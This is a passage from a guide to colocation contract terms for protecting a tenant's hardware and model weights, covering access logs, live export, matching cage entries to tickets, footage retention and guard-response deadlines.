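| Technician tickets | Who ordered and approved the work, technician, cabinet, task, start and finish, serial numbers of parts | Work without approval; a missing drive |
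| Key use | Key number, holder, reason, times taken and returned | Entry that bypassed the card reader |
| Camera footage | Camera, start and finish, any gaps | What the person did |
| Alarm faults | Sensor, start and finish, who switched it off or repaired it | A period when nobody would have noticed an intruder |

Operators should already keep many of these records under the Commission's regulation. Where appropriate, their logs must cover physical access and record when anyone stops or pauses the logging. Operators must also protect logs from changes and, as far as feasible, synchronise their clocks so that staff can compare records from different systems. The tenant is therefore mostly asking for a copy of existing records, though the regulation doesn't require operators to send them to tenants.

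Clocks should stay within one second of a common time source. If the camera runs three minutes behind the door reader, an investigator may watch footage of the wrong person. The tenant can test this during an inspection by opening the door in front of the camera and comparing the two timestamps.

The rest of the clause could say:

> The operator sends each record to the tenant within one minute and a status message every five minutes. The operator numbers the records consecutively and signs each batch electronically. If messages stop for 15 minutes, the operator phones the tenant. The operator keeps its own copy of the records for two years.

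The status message lets the tenant distinguish a period without events from a broken connection, since both can leave the log empty. Consecutive numbers reveal missing records, and the signature shows whether anyone altered a batch after the operator signed it. The tenant can test all of this by opening its own door at random times and checking that the right record arrives within a minute.

None of these checks exposes an event the operator's system never recorded, such as an entry with a master key. A simple sensor on the cage door, wired to the tenant's own system, would detect the entry. If the sensor records an opening that is missing from the operator's log, the tenant knows one of the two is wrong.

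Two years of door records should take up little storage. Google questioned Linwei Ding about 19 months after he started copying files, so one year of records would have been too short in his case.

### An opening without a ticket

The records are much more useful when software compares them. For each opening, the software searches for an approved ticket or visit that matches the person, space and approximate time. The table shows an invented example of one day at one cage.

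| Door open | Person | Approved work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:05–10:20 | Tenant's engineer | Visit, 09:00–11:00 | Match |
| 14:10–14:32 | Technician 27 | Replace one drive, 14:00–15:00 | Match |
| 22:15–22:19 | Technician 31 | Change a light, 22:00–23:00 | Match |
| 02:47–02:58 | Technician 27 | None | Unexplained |

Technician 27 had a valid card, so the last entry set off no alarm. It stands out only because nobody had approved any work. He may have had an innocent reason, such as going back for a tool, but the tenant should ask the site manager for the explanation and check it against the footage.

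With live delivery, the record arrives by 02:48. If the software alerts someone who phones the site within five minutes, the call reaches the guards by 02:53, while the technician is still in the cage. A guard can meet him at the door and check what he is carrying.

A monthly report would be of little help. If the opening happened on 1 October and the report arrived on 1 November, the tenant would learn of it 31 days later, and a site that keeps footage for only 30 days might already have deleted the recording. A weekly report would arrive while the footage still existed, but by then the drive could have left the country.

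Live matching of cage openings to tickets works only if staff file the tickets reliably. Suppose a busy cage has 20 openings a day and 2% lack a ticket because someone forgot to file it. The tenant would get about 12 false alerts a month, which seems manageable. If the operator's staff enter for routine maintenance without asking, the contract should require a ticket for those visits too, or the tenant will soon start to ignore the alerts.

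Matching also can't catch a forged order, which produces a valid ticket, or a technician who does more than his ticket allows. The call-back and the server's own alarms have to deal with those cases.

### Keeping and releasing footage

Equinix keeps footage for different periods at different sites, according to its security guide, which doesn't list them. The tenant should therefore set a retention period in the contract. Ninety days is realistic, since Digital Realty and STACK already keep some footage for about that long.

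Privacy is a better argument than storage cost against keeping camera footage for 90 days. The footage may show other tenants' staff, and the operator needs a lawful reason to keep it. Pointing the camera only at the tenant's door reduces the problem. Storage cost is a weak argument because a camera recording at two megabits per second, an assumed but plausible rate, produces about 22 GB a day, or just under 2 TB in 90 days.

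Getting hold of the footage can be harder than getting the operator to keep it. Under Nexcess' *Video surveillance policy* (2026), the hosting company releases recordings only with its legal department's permission. That protects the people in the footage, but a lawyer may not be available at 3 am. The contract should separate preservation from release:

> The operator preserves relevant footage within one hour of a request. A named tenant employee may view it on site within four hours, and the tenant receives a copy within 24 hours unless the law forbids it. The operator may blur people unconnected with the incident.

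The tenant can test this twice a year by requesting five minutes of footage of its own employee at the door. The test will show whether the process works and whether the camera captures a face.

### Minimum terms and remedies

A tenant in a shared row can't expect everything that a tenant with its own hall can. A cabinet lock may hold for only seconds against a crowbar, so a guard is unlikely to arrive in time. The tenant in the shared row therefore depends more on encryption, quick notice and a server that shuts down when someone opens the cabinet.

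Because contracts usually cap liability, damages are a poor remedy for stolen weights. Most of the remedies below instead require the operator to fix the problem or allow the tenant to end the contract. They should apply to each missed deadline rather than to a monthly average, because an operator that responds on time to 95% of alarms could still be late for the one that mattered.

"Evidence" in the last column means recorded cases, experiments or published practice support the need for the term. The exact deadlines are judgements unless marked otherwise in the table, and a tenant should adjust them to the site.

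| Term | Shared row | Cage | Private hall | Remedy for breach | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard response | Within 5 minutes of a cabinet alarm | Before the barriers give way, with a minute to spare | The same, measured at the hall door | Extra guard at the operator's cost until ten tests in a row succeed | Evidence for the timing condition, from official guidance and arithmetic; judgement for 5 minutes and the margin |
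| Emergency remote hands | 15 minutes after the call-back | 15 minutes after the call-back | 15 minutes after the call-back | No fee; the tenant may send its own contractor at once | Evidence for the call-back; judgement for the deadline |
| Cancelling access | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes, including plant rooms inside the hall | Operator checks the whole access list within a day | Evidence, from attacks by dismissed staff |
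| Incident notice | One hour, for the cabinet and its aisle | One hour, for the cage and the route to it | One hour, for the hall, corridors and plant | Free investigation; exit without charge if the operator hid the incident | Evidence, from late warnings to customers |
| Inspections | One a year, with an independent auditor for shared areas | One planned and one unannounced each year | The same, plus two tests of staff | Free repeat inspection; exit if serious faults remain after 30 days | Judgement, with DORA as a precedent |
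| Log export | Cabinet events live; aisle entries without names | All cage events live | All hall events live, including maintenance | Supervised entry only, at the operator's cost, until delivery resumes | Judgement for live delivery; evidence for keeping records over a year |
| Footage | 90 days of the aisle; viewing on site | 90 days of the door and racks; a copy within 24 hours | The same, or the tenant's own cameras | Operator pays for the investigation and corrects the fault | Evidence that 90 days is practical; judgement that it is enough |
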